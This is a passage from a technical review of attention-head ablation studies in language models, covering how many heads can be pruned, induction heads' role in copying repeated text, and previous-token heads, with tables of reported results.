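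These interactions limit what quick search methods can find. The regression in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* assumes that the effects of removing several heads roughly add up, and treats any interaction as noise. This works for heads that have a large effect on their own, but it would probably miss the pair in the first example. Each round ablates a random 2% of heads, so any given pair is removed together about once in 2,500 rounds, and the study ran only 100. When the study kept the heads it had identified for a task and zeroed most of the others, the model performed poorly, so heads that look unimportant individually evidently matter together.

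### How many heads can go at once

*Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) found that about 70% of the heads in OPT-66B could be removed with little change in average accuracy across 14 language tasks. OPT-66B is an open model from Meta with 66 billion parameters and 4,608 heads. Ablating every head separately would have taken too much computation, so the researchers ranked the heads with the same kind of sensitivity score that Michel and colleagues used. They then zeroed the heads in steps of 10%, starting with the least important.

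Heads were ranked separately for each task, so the result doesn't show that OPT-66B can do without the same 70% on every task. Accuracy, the measure used, can also hide a good deal of damage. The intact model already scored poorly on one task, so it had little accuracy to lose, and on two others accuracy without examples in the prompt rose after 70% of the heads were removed. Bansal and colleagues also suggest that models like this one may be under-trained, in which case a better-trained model might have fewer heads to spare.

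In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how many heads they could remove from 14 Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 models while keeping each model within 1% of its original MMLU accuracy. Using the best of several ways to choose the heads, they could remove 12.18% on average, and no more than 21% from any model.

| Study | Model | Heads removed together | Loss |
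|---|---|---|---|
| Michel and colleagues | English–French translation model | 20% | None noticeable |
| Michel and colleagues | BERT | 40% | None noticeable |
| Bansal and colleagues | OPT-66B | About 70% | Little change in average accuracy on 14 tasks |
| Sandoval-Segura and colleagues | 14 models, 0.5 to 14 billion parameters | 6% to 21% | Within 1% on MMLU |
| Sok and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B, Qwen3-4B | Pruning ratio of 12.5% | 0.7 and 0.6 points on average over eight multiple-choice tests |
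| Sok and colleagues | Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B | Pruning ratio of 25% | 2.2 and 4.2 points on the same tests |

Separate teams have also confirmed that a sizeable set of heads can be removed together, in models from half a billion to 66 billion parameters. They have not agreed on how large that set is, because that depends on how much loss the experimenters tolerate, how carefully they choose the heads and how many they try to remove. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set their thresholds to remove at most about 30% of heads, so they could not have found a figure like 70%.

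The share of heads that can be removed has no obvious relation to model size. In the Qwen2.5 base models, it was 14% at 0.5 billion parameters, 8% at 1.5 billion, 9% at 3 billion, 8% at 7 billion and 11% at 14 billion. Fine-tuning changes the share, but not in a consistent direction. It raised the share from 8% in the OLMo 2 base model to between 19% and 21% in the three fine-tuned versions, but lowered it from 17% to 11% in Llama-3.1-8B.

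### Removable for one task

Most of these experiments use multiple-choice tests, where the model only has to rank a few given answers. Such tests can make heads look redundant even when removing them makes the model much worse at writing out answers. When Sok and colleagues pruned Qwen3-4B at a ratio of 12.5%, its accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU fell only from 70.1% to 69.0%, but its accuracy fell from 86.1% to 31.7% on the mathematics problems of GSM8K and from 75.0% to 54.3% on a set of programming problems.

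The drop on GSM8K was much smaller in the other models, from 71.5% to 66.7% in Gemma-3-12B and from 49.1% to 44.5% in Llama-3.1-8B. But mathematics seems to need more heads in general. Even removing five random heads lowered Llama-3.1-8B's GSM8K score by about 6%.

Ordinary text can also be a stricter test than multiple choice. When Sok and colleagues pruned Llama-3.1-8B at a ratio of 25%, its average multiple-choice score fell by only 4.2 points, but its perplexity on Wikipedia articles rose from 7.71 to 20.55. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so the loss rose by nearly one nat, and the model gave the correct next token, on geometric average, less than 40% of its former probability.

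In OPT-66B, the important heads for different tasks overlap, but not completely. Bansal and colleagues pruned the model using a ranking of heads from one task and tested it on another. In three tasks they examined closely, accuracy barely changed until half the heads were removed, whichever ranking they used. When they removed 70%, using the ranking from a reading-comprehension task sharply reduced accuracy on two common-sense tasks. The half that can be removed is therefore fairly general, but some of the next 20% can be removed only for particular tasks.

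In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) measured how many heads were irrelevant to different tasks in four Llama 3 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They froze each model and trained a gate between 0 and 1 on each head's output, once with a slight pressure to open the gates and once with a slight pressure to close them. A head's gate stays open both times if the task needs the head, and follows the pressure if the head is irrelevant. By this test, 63.0% of heads were irrelevant to questions about syntax and 64.6% to common-sense questions, but 39.0% to mathematics.

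Nam and colleagues fitted the gates from ten random starting points, and the heads that appeared useless differed each time, so these figures don't describe a fixed set. Across all the tasks, 84.0% of heads helped or hindered in at least one fit. On syntax, fewer than 2% of heads helped in all ten fits, and on mathematics the share was between 18% and 38%, depending on the model. Some of this variation may be noise in the fitting. Nam and colleagues think the models contain many overlapping sets of heads, each sufficient for the task, so a head that one set doesn't include can be part of another. That would also explain why so many heads can be removed individually with little loss.

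### Heads that rest on the first token

The heads most likely to be idle are those that put most of their attention on the first token of the text, a pattern known as an attention sink. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so it has to attend to something even when nothing in the text matches its query. In many models the first token is a marker for the start of the text, which has no content and is always available.

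Attention to the first token moves very little information. Mudarisov and colleagues measured value vectors in five models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families, and found that the first token's was typically 3 to 10 times shorter than others in the same head. Suppose ordinary value vectors have length 1, the first token's has length 0.1, and a head puts 95% of its attention weight on that token. The head's result then has a length of at most 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.145. When the first token is a start marker, its value vector is also the same on every text, because it has no earlier tokens to read from.

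Sok and colleagues call heads that attend heavily to the first token "dumping grounds" for spare attention. In all three of their models, removing the heads with the most attention on the first token one at a time had almost no effect on MMLU accuracy, especially in the later layers. The pattern was less reliable in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, where removing such heads sometimes lowered accuracy.

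Heavy attention to the first token is nevertheless a poor sign that a head is idle. According to *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (2026), Gu and colleagues found in 2024 that more than 70% of heads show this pattern. Yet when Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose heads by their attention to the first token, they could remove only 4.61% of heads on average before MMLU accuracy fell by more than 1%. In the four OLMo 2 models, they could remove only 0.4% to 2.1%. A better sign in most models was a small output compared with other heads in the same layer. This makes sense, since a head can have a small output because it attends to several tokens with short value vectors, and a head that attends mostly to the first token can still read something important from the others.

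Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose a new set of heads to zero for every input, so a head among the 12.18% they call inactive may have been active on another question. They also recount a 2024 experiment in which Guo and colleagues zeroed three heads of Llama-2-7B one at a time. The effect on the loss depended on whether the text came from Wikipedia or from GitHub, a site for sharing program code. None of these studies has found a head that does nothing on every kind of text, and a test on one benchmark couldn't show that one exists.

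## Induction heads and the copying of repeated sequences

General benchmarks test many abilities at once, which is partly why so many heads seem removable when models are scored on them. Ablation gives clearer results on narrower tests, most commonly tests of copying. When a text repeats an earlier passage, language models predict the repeat very well, and induction heads are the main candidates for the mechanism.

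In a story that has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" a few times, an induction head at the next "Mrs" attends to "Dursley" and raises its score as the next word. This usually improves the prediction, but not when a different name follows. Olsson and colleagues found that as induction heads formed during training, their models got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" after several mentions of "Mrs Dursley".

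### The definition and the score

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by two properties, which it must show on a sequence of random tokens that repeats:

- Prefix matching: the head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.
- Copying: the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

The tokens are random because ordinary text has too many other clues to the next token. A head might attend to "Dursley" just because it is the kind of word that follows "Mrs". In a random sequence, the next token can be predicted only from the repetition.

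An induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer to record which token came before each position, so models with only one layer never develop induction heads.

The induction score measures the first property. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, compute it on a sequence of $N$ tokens that appears twice in a row:

$$I = \frac{a_{N+1,\,2} + a_{N+2,\,3} + \dots + a_{2N-1,\,N}}{N-1}$$

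Here $a_{i,j}$ is the head's attention from position $i$ to position $j$. In the sequence A B C D E A B C D E, $N$ is 5 and the second copy starts at position 6. The token at position 6 is A, which was followed by B at position 2 in the first copy, so the formula uses the attention from position 6 to position 2. For the second B, it uses the attention from position 7 to position 3, which holds C, and so on up to position 9. The formula leaves out the final E because the first E was the end of the first copy.

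If a head gives these four positions 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 of its attention, its score is the average, 0.8. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the preceding tokens would score about 0.14 on this short sequence and less than 0.001 on the 1,000-token sequence that Bajaj and colleagues use.

### Looking at the right token and raising it

The formula contains only attention weights, so a head can score highly whatever it does with the token it attends to. Olsson and colleagues measure copying separately, using a score from −1 to 1 that reflects how much of the head's direct increase to the logits goes to the attended token.

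A head's induction score and copying score can differ a lot. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one head that repeats text word for word had an induction score of 0.75 and a copying score of 0.89. Another head, which attends to the matching word when a sentence appears again in a second language, had an induction score of 0.85 but a copying score of only 0.20. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers have to process this head's output before it helps the prediction. Their models with more than 16 layers also contained a few heads that attended to the right token but lowered its logit.

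Heads that attend like induction heads but oppose copying don't meet the definition of an induction head. But the later studies below choose which heads to ablate by attention alone, so they may have removed some of these heads along with the induction heads. That would make induction heads look less important than they are, because removing a head that opposes copying should help the model copy.

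The definition also doesn't cover everything an induction head does. Redwood Research tested this in its replication of Olsson and colleagues' work, using two-layer models without MLPs. The team replaced the induction head's attention pattern with a simple rule: attend to the first token and to exact matches. This recovered about 65% of the increase in loss caused by ablating the head. Letting the rule match on two preceding tokens instead of one recovered another 10%.

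### The first knockouts

In the original ablations, Olsson and colleagues measured the token-loss difference, which is how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. They used it as a general measure of how well a model learns from context, not as a direct measure of copying. In all their models with at least two layers, the difference rose abruptly to about 0.4 nats early in training, just as induction heads formed.

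"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (Olsson et al., 2022) reports zeroing heads one at a time in models with one to six layers, while holding all attention patterns at their values from the unablated run. The ablations were repeated throughout training. In the models without MLPs, induction heads accounted for almost all of the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, the paper's measure of in-context learning.

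The model's structure gives good reason to trust this result. In a model without MLPs, ignoring the final rescaling, the logits are a sum of terms from the heads plus one term that depends only on the current token. Earlier text can therefore affect the logits only through the heads, and ablating a head while holding the attention patterns fixed removes exactly the terms that involve it.

They also ran the ablations in small models with MLPs but call that evidence "only suggestive". Removing a head changes the input to every later MLP, which can disrupt neurons unrelated to the head's normal role. An MLP that draws on two heads may also work reasonably well with one, so removing either head alone would understate its importance. The results were also less consistent. In the six-layer model, removing one induction head changed the token-loss difference in the opposite direction from removing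 the others. They did not ablate heads in their full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, because the compute required grows faster than the size of the model.

In the models without MLPs, removing most of the other heads increased the token-loss difference, but this difference can grow even when a model gets worse. Suppose a model's loss is 3.5 nats at the 50th token and 3.1 at the 500th, a difference of 0.4. Removing a head that helps with common word pairs might raise these losses to 4.2 and 3.6. The model is now worse at both positions, but the difference has grown to 0.6 because the model can use earlier text to make up for some of the lost knowledge, and it has more earlier text at the 500th token.

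More recent work has extended the ablations to larger models with MLPs. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compared an ordinary model with one that gained layers during training and one that runs some of its layers twice. In all three, removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more than removing function-vector heads, whose output summarizes the task that a prompt demonstrates. To keep the two groups separate, the study excluded the top 2% of each kind from the ranking of the other. Removing induction heads also did more damage at later positions in the text, which makes sense because later tokens have more earlier text to match.

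The comparison supports the claim that induction heads help models with MLPs use context. It doesn't show that they account for most of the benefit of context in these models, although they did in the small models without MLPs.

### Removing one head

Copying is easier to interpret than the token-loss difference. Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, tested copying in eight small models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families. He zeroed the head with the highest induction score in each model and measured how much worse the model became at completing copied sequences. For comparison, he also zeroed 24 random heads, one at a time, and the whole MLP in the induction head's layer.

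The table gives the drop in the copying score. A negative number means the model copied better after the removal. The last column gives the number of standard deviations between the top head's effect and the average effect of the random heads.

| Model | Intact score | Drop without top head | Drop without MLP | Distance from random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 11.40 | 1.41 | 2.16 | 0.9 |
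| DistilGPT2 | 12.66 | 0.10 | 0.26 | −0.1 |
| GPT-2 small | 12.57 | −0.06 | 0.12 | −1.5 |
| OPT-125M | 12.25 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 9.6 |
| Pythia-160M | 17.68 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 4.2 |
| OPT-350M | 12.44 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| GPT-2 medium | 12.63 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.1 |
| Pythia-410M | 12.36 | 0.09 | −0.27 | 2.1 |

Ablating the top induction head lowered the copying score by a statistically significant amount only in OPT-125M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, and in Pythia-410M the drop was less than 1% of the intact model's score. The drop in Pythia-70M was much larger, but ablating random heads in that model also lowered the score so much that the top induction head didn't stand out. GPT-2 small copied slightly better without its top induction head.

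A model evidently doesn't always depend on a head with a high induction score. Every head in the experiment scored between 0.87 and 0.98, so each attended almost entirely to the right token. A model with several such heads can still copy repeated sequences after one is ablated.

Removing the MLP did more damage than removing the head in five of the eight models. The comparison is uneven because an MLP is much larger than a head and contributes to many kinds of prediction. An MLP works on each position separately, so it can't find or move the repeated token. But the result does rule out a simple account in which copying depends on attention alone. Saldaña Ulloa concludes only that induction circuits play some causal part.

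He also checked whether the damage was specific to copying. Removing the top induction head in Pythia-160M barely changed the model's ability to tell real words from impossible letter strings.

### Removing five heads

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* simultaneously removed the five heads with the highest induction scores. Each prompt was 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The "copying gain" is the average loss on the original tokens minus the average loss on the copy. In GPT-2 small, these losses are 12.61 and 0.21 nats, for a gain of 12.40.

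The study used mean ablation, with averages taken from the same kind of repeated text. It also removed a larger group of connected heads, identified from the model's weights. This group contains all five induction heads in GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, and three or four of the five in the other models.

| Model | Second-copy loss, intact | Second-copy loss without five heads | Gain lost without five heads | Gain lost without the larger group | Gain lost without random heads outside the group |
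|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.21 | 7.65 | 60.8% | 94.7% (30 heads) | 2.4% |
| Pythia-160M | 7.33 | 17.34 | 60.0% | 86.2% (25 heads) | 6.9% |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.20 | 0.62 | 4.7% | 93.4% (47 heads) | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 0.24 | 0.59 | 3.6% | 108.5% (184 heads) | 23.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.41 | 5.43 | 41.3% | 97.1% (443 heads) | 2.9% |

Each random set in the last column has as many heads as the larger group. The table omits GPT-Neo because removing random heads also destroyed its copying.

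Removing five induction heads from GPT-2 small almost stopped it from copying repeated sequences. The geometric mean probability of the correct token fell from 81% to 0.05%. Removing five random heads from the same layers reduced the gain from repetition by a median of only 0.5%. On ordinary text, removing the five induction heads raised the loss by only 0.09 nats.

Copying also suffers in GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large, though it remains far better than in GPT-2 small after the same ablation. The small percentage losses understate the damage because the gain is measured in nats, and most of it comes from raising the right token's probability from a very low value to a moderate one. In GPT-2 medium, losing 4.7% of the gain lowers that probability from about 82% to 54%.

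Size alone doesn't explain this resilience, because Pythia-2.8B is larger than any of the GPT-2 models and still lost 41.3% of its gain. In GPT-2 medium and large, other heads may take over the copying after the ablation, or may already have been doing part of it. Removing the larger group did stop the copying in both models, but in GPT-2 large that group is a quarter of all heads, and removing it raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats, so the model lost much more than its ability to copy.

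### Removing all the induction heads

Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, zeroed every head they classed as an induction head in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. As a control, they zeroed an equal number of other heads chosen at random.

One experiment uses sequences that are harder to predict than plain repeats. Each sequence is made by arranging a few random tokens in several fixed orders, then stringing these chunks together at random. With the chunks "b c a" and "c b a", for example, the token c comes before a in the first and before b in the second. A head that attends equally to every token that has followed c will often be wrong. The model has to use the tokens before c to work out which chunk it is in.

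All three models learned to predict these sequences from the context. Without their induction heads, the two smaller models fell to chance. The 3-billion-parameter model became much worse but stayed above chance. The control ablations had little or no effect in any of the models.

Either the largest model has another way to predict the sequences, or the method for identifying induction heads missed some. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but it does show that induction heads matter for more than the simplest repeats. In the later layers, Saanum and colleagues found induction heads that learned over the course of the sequence to attend to the right chunk. One of them made the same kind of distinction in an English text about San Antonio and San Francisco, attending more to "Antonio" when the context pointed to that city.

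*Spectral Probe-Circuits* tested models of about the same size on a much weaker form of repetition. A random pair of tokens, A B, appears once in a long stretch of random filler, and the model must predict B when A appears again. Pythia 1B was right 4.05% of the time and OLMo 1B 1.00%. OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion per token, was right 4.80% of the time.

In each of these models, a small set of heads accounted for nearly all the damage from ablating induction heads. Three heads accounted for 94% of it in Pythia 1B, and four accounted for all of it in OLMoE. A comparison with random heads from the same layers showed that the choice of heads matters. But when a model is right only 1% of the time, losing the ability completely lowers its accuracy by only one percentage point.

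The models score low here because one matching token is much weaker evidence of a repeat than a long run of them, not because they are bad at copying. Twenty tokens into an exact copy, all twenty preceding tokens match the earlier text, and induction heads often use several of them. Even GPT-2 small, a much smaller model, assigns the right token a probability of 81% on a long repeat.

### Models with 7 to 9 billion parameters

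Bajaj and colleagues tested larger models on two tasks, one with a weak cue and one with a strong cue. They used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

In the first task, the model reads 500 common English words in random order, then one word repeated from the middle of the list. A model that tends to recall items in order should favour the word that followed it in the list. Bajaj and colleagues averaged the results over 5,000 shuffled lists to cancel out associations between particular words, such as "blue" and "sky". They then removed up to 300 heads, starting with those that had the highest induction scores. For comparison, they removed random heads from outside the top 300.

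The table gives the probability of the next word in the list. If a model divided all its probability evenly among the 500 words, each would get 0.002.

| Model | One induction head removed | 100 induction heads removed | 100 random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, instruct | 0.0042 | 0.0002 | 0.0059 |
| Mistral, instruct | 0.0430 | 0.0142 | 0.0687 |
| Gemma, instruct | 0.0035 | 0.0016 | 0.0144 |
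| Llama, instruct | 0.0007 | 0.0006 | 0.0017 |
| Qwen, base | 0.0012 | 0.0003 | 0.0027 |
| Mistral, base | 0.0006 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 |
| Gemma, base | 0.0676 | 0.0021 | 0.0048 |
| Llama, base | 0.0010 | 0.0009 | 0.0093 |

In the instruct version of Qwen, the probability fell by about 96% between the first removal and the hundredth. It also fell substantially in Mistral and Gemma. Llama had almost no tendency to favour the next word, so the ablation had little to remove.

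Removing random heads usually had the opposite effect and made the next word more likely. Bajaj and colleagues suggest that some of these heads normally compete with copying. This result resembles the earlier finding that small models gained more from context after other heads were removed. In both cases, copying may account for more of the prediction because the model is worse at everything else.

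The base version of Gemma is an exception. It had the strongest tendency to recall words in order, with a probability of 0.0713 before ablation, and ablating 100 random heads reduced this almost as much as ablating 100 induction heads. The difference was clearer with 50 heads, where ablating induction heads lowered the probability to 0.0028 and ablating random heads lowered it to 0.0368.

Bajaj and colleagues also tried a gentler ablation, which makes the head attend evenly to all earlier positions. They call it mean ablation, although it doesn't replace the head's output with an average. It also caused a drop, but a smaller one.

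The paper's induction scores call for some caution. They average between 0.26 and 0.54 across all heads, depending on the model, and vary little from head to head. By the formula, a typical head would put a quarter to a half of its attention on one particular token out of more than a thousand, while in other studies only a few heads in a model do so. The description may leave out some rescaling. This rescaling wouldn't matter if it preserved the order of the heads, and the contrast with random heads suggests that the ranking is at least roughly right.

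The other problem is that, for the base versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, the figures for 150 and 250 removed heads are identical to five decimal places, as are those for 200 and 300. Separate ablations would hardly ever agree that closely, so the figures for more than 100 heads are best ignored.

### Reproducing a list

The second task gives the models a much stronger cue. Each prompt contains ten lists of 14 random letters. The first nine are each followed by an exact copy, and the model has to copy the tenth. Mistral and Gemma didn't learn this reliably, so Bajaj and colleagues report results only for Llama and Qwen. They measured how often the model followed a letter with the next one in the list.

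The intact models, including Llama, did so almost every time, at rates of 0.97 to 1.00. Llama's flat result on the word lists therefore means only that a single repeated word isn't enough to make it recall items in order, not that it can't.

Removing 50 induction heads from the instruct version of Llama lowered the rate to 0.28, compared with 0.90 when 50 random heads were removed. In the instruct version of Qwen, the rate fell to zero, and removing random heads did no harm. The rate also fell to zero in the base version of Qwen, but there removing random heads lowered it to 0.60.

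The result was less clear for the base version of Llama. Its rate was 0.64 without 50 induction heads and 0.80 without 50 random ones, but removing 25 random heads did slightly more damage than removing 25 induction heads. Results varied widely from prompt to prompt, so these differences may be noise. All four models did badly with 100 random heads removed, so 100 is too many for a fair comparison on this task.

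### How far the finding holds

Removing several of the heads with the highest induction scores damages verbatim copying of repeated text far more than removing the same number of other heads. Separate teams have found this in GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen and Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters, and it holds under both zero and mean ablation. The results for Mistral and Gemma are consistent with this, but they come from one team and rely on a weak test that uses a single repeated word.

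The number of heads that must be removed is much less consistent. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) removed between one and ten induction heads and tested whether models could still detect patterns in their prompts. Removing one head did little, while removing more than three effectively disabled the ability. In the list-copying task, removing a single head made no difference, and serious damage required removing between 10 and 50. The tasks and models differ too much to give a typical number.

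There are also several exceptions to the main finding:

- In GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large, the right token keeps a probability of more than 50% after the top five heads are gone.
- Qwen2.5-3B still predicts its shuffled chunks better than chance without any of the heads classed as induction heads.
- In GPT-Neo, and in the base version of Gemma-2-9B once 100 heads are gone, random heads do nearly as much damage as induction heads, or more.
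- Llama-3.1-8B gives mixed results. Its base version shows no clear difference between induction heads and random heads at some set sizes, and *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* reports that removing induction heads easily breaks the model altogether.

The broader claim that induction heads provide most of what a model gains from context has strong ablation evidence only in small models without MLPs. A model could depend on induction heads to copy random sequences but use other heads to work out a new task from a few examples.

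## Previous-token heads and their role in induction

An induction head can't work alone. When a story reaches "Mrs" for the second time, the head has to attend to "Dursley", but nothing in the token "Dursley" indicates that "Mrs" came before it. An earlier head has to supply that information. The usual candidate is a previous-token head, which attends mainly to the token just before the current one. Olsson and colleagues describe how the two heads work together:

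1. At "Dursley", the previous-token head attends to "Mrs" and writes a vector into the residual stream that means roughly "the token before this one was 'Mrs'".
2. At the second "Mrs", in a later layer, the induction head forms a query from the current token. The query matches the key of any position that carries the mark for "Mrs".
3. The induction head therefore attends to "Dursley" and raises its logit.

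Write $e(t)$ for the vector of token $t$, and $M$ for the product of the previous-token head's value and output matrices. If that head attends only to the previous token, position $j$ holds $e(t_j) + M e(t_{j-1})$ afterwards. Ignoring everything else in the residual stream, the induction head's match between the current position $i$ and an earlier position $j$ is:

$$q_i \cdot k_j = W_Q e(t_i) \cdot W_K e(t_j) + W_Q e(t_i) \cdot W_K M e(t_{j-1})$$

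The second term compares the current token with the token before position $j$, and training can make it large when the two match. Without the previous-token head, only the first term is left, and it contains no information about the tokens before position $j$.

Olsson and colleagues tested this reasoning by changing the architecture so that every head could mix the previous position's key into the current one, in a proportion learned during training. With this change, one-layer models showed the abrupt gain in in-context learning that they otherwise never show, and deeper models showed it earlier. Ordinary one-layer models therefore seem to lack the gain because their keys don't depend on the previous token.

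### How a head finds the previous position

GPT-2 small adds a vector to each token to encode its position, but its heads don't seem to need these vectors to find the previous token. When ten neighbouring positions share the same averaged vector, the main previous-token heads still attend to the previous token, and the model's predictions hardly change.

Previous-token heads rely on the rule that a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Some heads in the first layers spread their attention fairly evenly over the text so far, and their output gives later layers a better record of position. Previous-token heads in the third and fourth layers use this record to give later positions higher scores. That alone would favour the current token, but these heads also lower the score of any token that matches the current one, so the token just before it scores highest. The method works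 badly when the same token occurs twice in a row, because the heads then lower the previous token's score too.

These early heads are imprecise. One of them gives the previous token about twice as much attention as everything else combined. For a head in the fifth layer, which appears to combine the signals from several earlier heads, the ratio is about a hundred to one. Whether a head counts as a previous-token head is therefore a matter of degree. In 69 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, the previous token gets more attention on average than any other relative position, but few people would call all 69 previous-token heads.

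A previous-token head's attention can also depend on the content of the tokens. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) split one such head into smaller components and examined its attention from "went" back to "John". Components that respond to names contributed strongly to this attention, and ablating them together with some more general components suppressed it.

### Separating where a head attends from what it copies

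If the two-step account is right, removing the previous-token heads should stop induction even though the induction heads are intact. But the removal should do no harm if the induction heads' attention patterns are held at their normal values. The pattern-preserving ablation of Olsson and colleagues holds them there, so their knockouts would have missed this role of previous-token heads.

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues tested both predictions in a two-layer model without MLPs. They trained it on sequences of images, not text. Each sequence shows two handwritten characters, each followed by an arbitrary label, and then repeats one of the characters. The model has to give the repeated character's label, and did so correctly 99.99% of the time. A previous-token head at a label can record which character came before it, and an induction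 head can then find the label that follows the matching character.

Singh and colleagues removed either the three first-layer heads that attended to the previous token or the other five. In one version they held the second layer's attention patterns fixed, so that damage could come only through the values, and in the other they held the values fixed, leaving only the attention patterns to be affected.

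| First-layer heads removed | Accuracy, attention patterns held fixed | Accuracy, values held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Three previous-token heads | 99.85% | 69.87% |
| Five other heads | 34.27% | 99.32% |

The previous-token heads matter almost entirely because they determine where the induction heads attend, as the simple account predicts. Accuracy stayed above 50%, the score for guessing between the two labels in the sequence, so the second layer had some other way to find the right label. The other five heads affect what the induction heads copy, a role that is not part of the simple account.

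The model also had spare capacity. Of the three previous-token heads, only one had a strong effect when removed alone. But when Singh and colleagues kept just one head in each layer, each of the three worked in at least one pair, and the best pair reached 90% with the values held fixed. Some induction heads could use output from several previous-token heads, and some previous-token heads fed several induction heads.

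### Removing the heads from language models

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* zeroed previous-token heads in the three models from its induction-head test. It removed every head whose main pattern was attention to the previous token, if that attention was at least 100 times stronger than a baseline. The models again had to complete a random pair of tokens that had appeared once in random filler.

| Model | Previous-token heads removed | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy without them | Accuracy without random heads |
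|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 8 | 4.05% | 0.00% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 9 | 1.00% | 0.00% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE | 8 | 4.80% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

All three results go in the predicted direction, but the models had very low accuracy to begin with. On 2,000 test sequences, OLMo's 1.00% is 20 correct answers and Pythia's 4.05% is 81. In OLMoE, removing random heads caused most of the same drop in accuracy.

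The random controls are also weaker than they look. The study probably reused them from its induction-head ablation, which removed only three or four heads. The two sets of controls are identical to two decimal places in all three models, which is unlikely if they came from separate experiments. If they were reused, they don't match the number of heads removed here. A single random draw can also be misleading. When the study repeated one of its other controls in Pythia 1B with eight new draws, accuracy ranged from 0.65% to 28.30%.

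The ablation also left the induction heads intact only in Pythia. In OLMo and OLMoE, the previous-token set shares some heads with the induction set, so the ablation removed both kinds at once. Some of the removed heads are also in layers too late to supply the induction heads. The two induction heads that account for nearly all of OLMo's performance on this test are in the third and fifth layers, so its strongest previous-token head, in the twelfth, can't be marking positions for them.

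The study also tested a GPT-2-sized model that got 16.1% of the sequences right, which left more room for a drop. Removing any one of three previous-token heads lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point, while removing any one of three induction heads lowered it by 5 to 10 points. The small drops could mean that several previous-token heads do the same job, or that these three hardly matter.

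An experiment on GPT-2 small started from a much higher baseline. The model gave "turtle" a probability of 99% after a prompt that included "ninja turtle" and ended with another "ninja". The experiment then redirected the precise head in the fifth layer to mark "pirate" instead of "turtle" as the word after "ninja", and doubled the head's output. The model now gave "pirate" 65% and "turtle" 26%. This is good evidence that the mark guides copying, because general damage wouldn't have produced such a specific wrong answer. But the experiment used only one prompt, and without the doubling the probabilities barely changed, perhaps because other previous-token heads were still marking the right word.

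### Models that read in both directions

The clearest ablation results come from a different kind of language model, the masked diffusion model. It learns to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text, so it can use the words on both sides of a gap. In *Induction in Both Directions*, Catruna and Radoi (2026) trained small such models with two or three layers and no MLPs. They measured induction by how much the correct token's log-probability rises when the surrounding sequence also appears elsewhere in the text.

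Each model had one dominant first-layer head that attended to the previous token and one that attended to the next. Catruna and Radoi mean-ablated one head at a time, using averages from texts without repetition.

| Model | Induction score (nats) | Drop without previous-token head | Drop without next-token head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, run A | 3.59 | 2.10 | 2.11 |
| Two layers, run B | 3.54 | 2.07 | 1.62 |
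| Two layers, run C | 3.88 | 2.47 | 1.88 |
| Three layers, run A | 4.73 | 3.02 | 3.30 |
| Three layers, run B | 4.67 | 3.30 | 2.57 |
| Three layers, run C | 4.51 | 3.00 | 2.16 |

In the run where they describe every first-layer head, removing any of the others did much less damage. The two drops can add up to more than the whole score because both removals disrupt the same later copying step.

They also built prompts in which one earlier passage matches the gap's left neighbour and supports answer A, while another matches its right neighbour and supports answer B. The intact models gave the two answers nearly equal probability. Removing the previous-token head shifted the prediction towards B, and removing the next-token head shifted it towards A. Each head therefore supplies the information that the account attributes to it.

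Ordinary language models may depend less on any one previous-token head than diffusion models do. Their induction heads can form the query from the current token, which is visible. In a diffusion model, every gap contains the same mask token, so the query, like the key, has to come from neighbouring tokens. Catruna and Radoi examined the weights and found that the first-layer heads supplied both the query and the key. Removing one of these heads therefore damages both sides of the match.

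### Learning to add one too many

A related pair of heads seems to do more than copy. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave models prompts such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=", where 7 continues the pattern. With 16 examples and single-digit numbers, Gemma-2 9B followed the pattern 86% of the time.

Ye and colleagues traced the extra one through two groups of heads. Eight previous-token heads attend from each example's answer to the equals sign just before it, where the model has already computed the ordinary sum. They appear to record that the answer differs from that sum. Six later heads attend from the final equals sign to the example answers, retrieve this record and shift the new answer by one.

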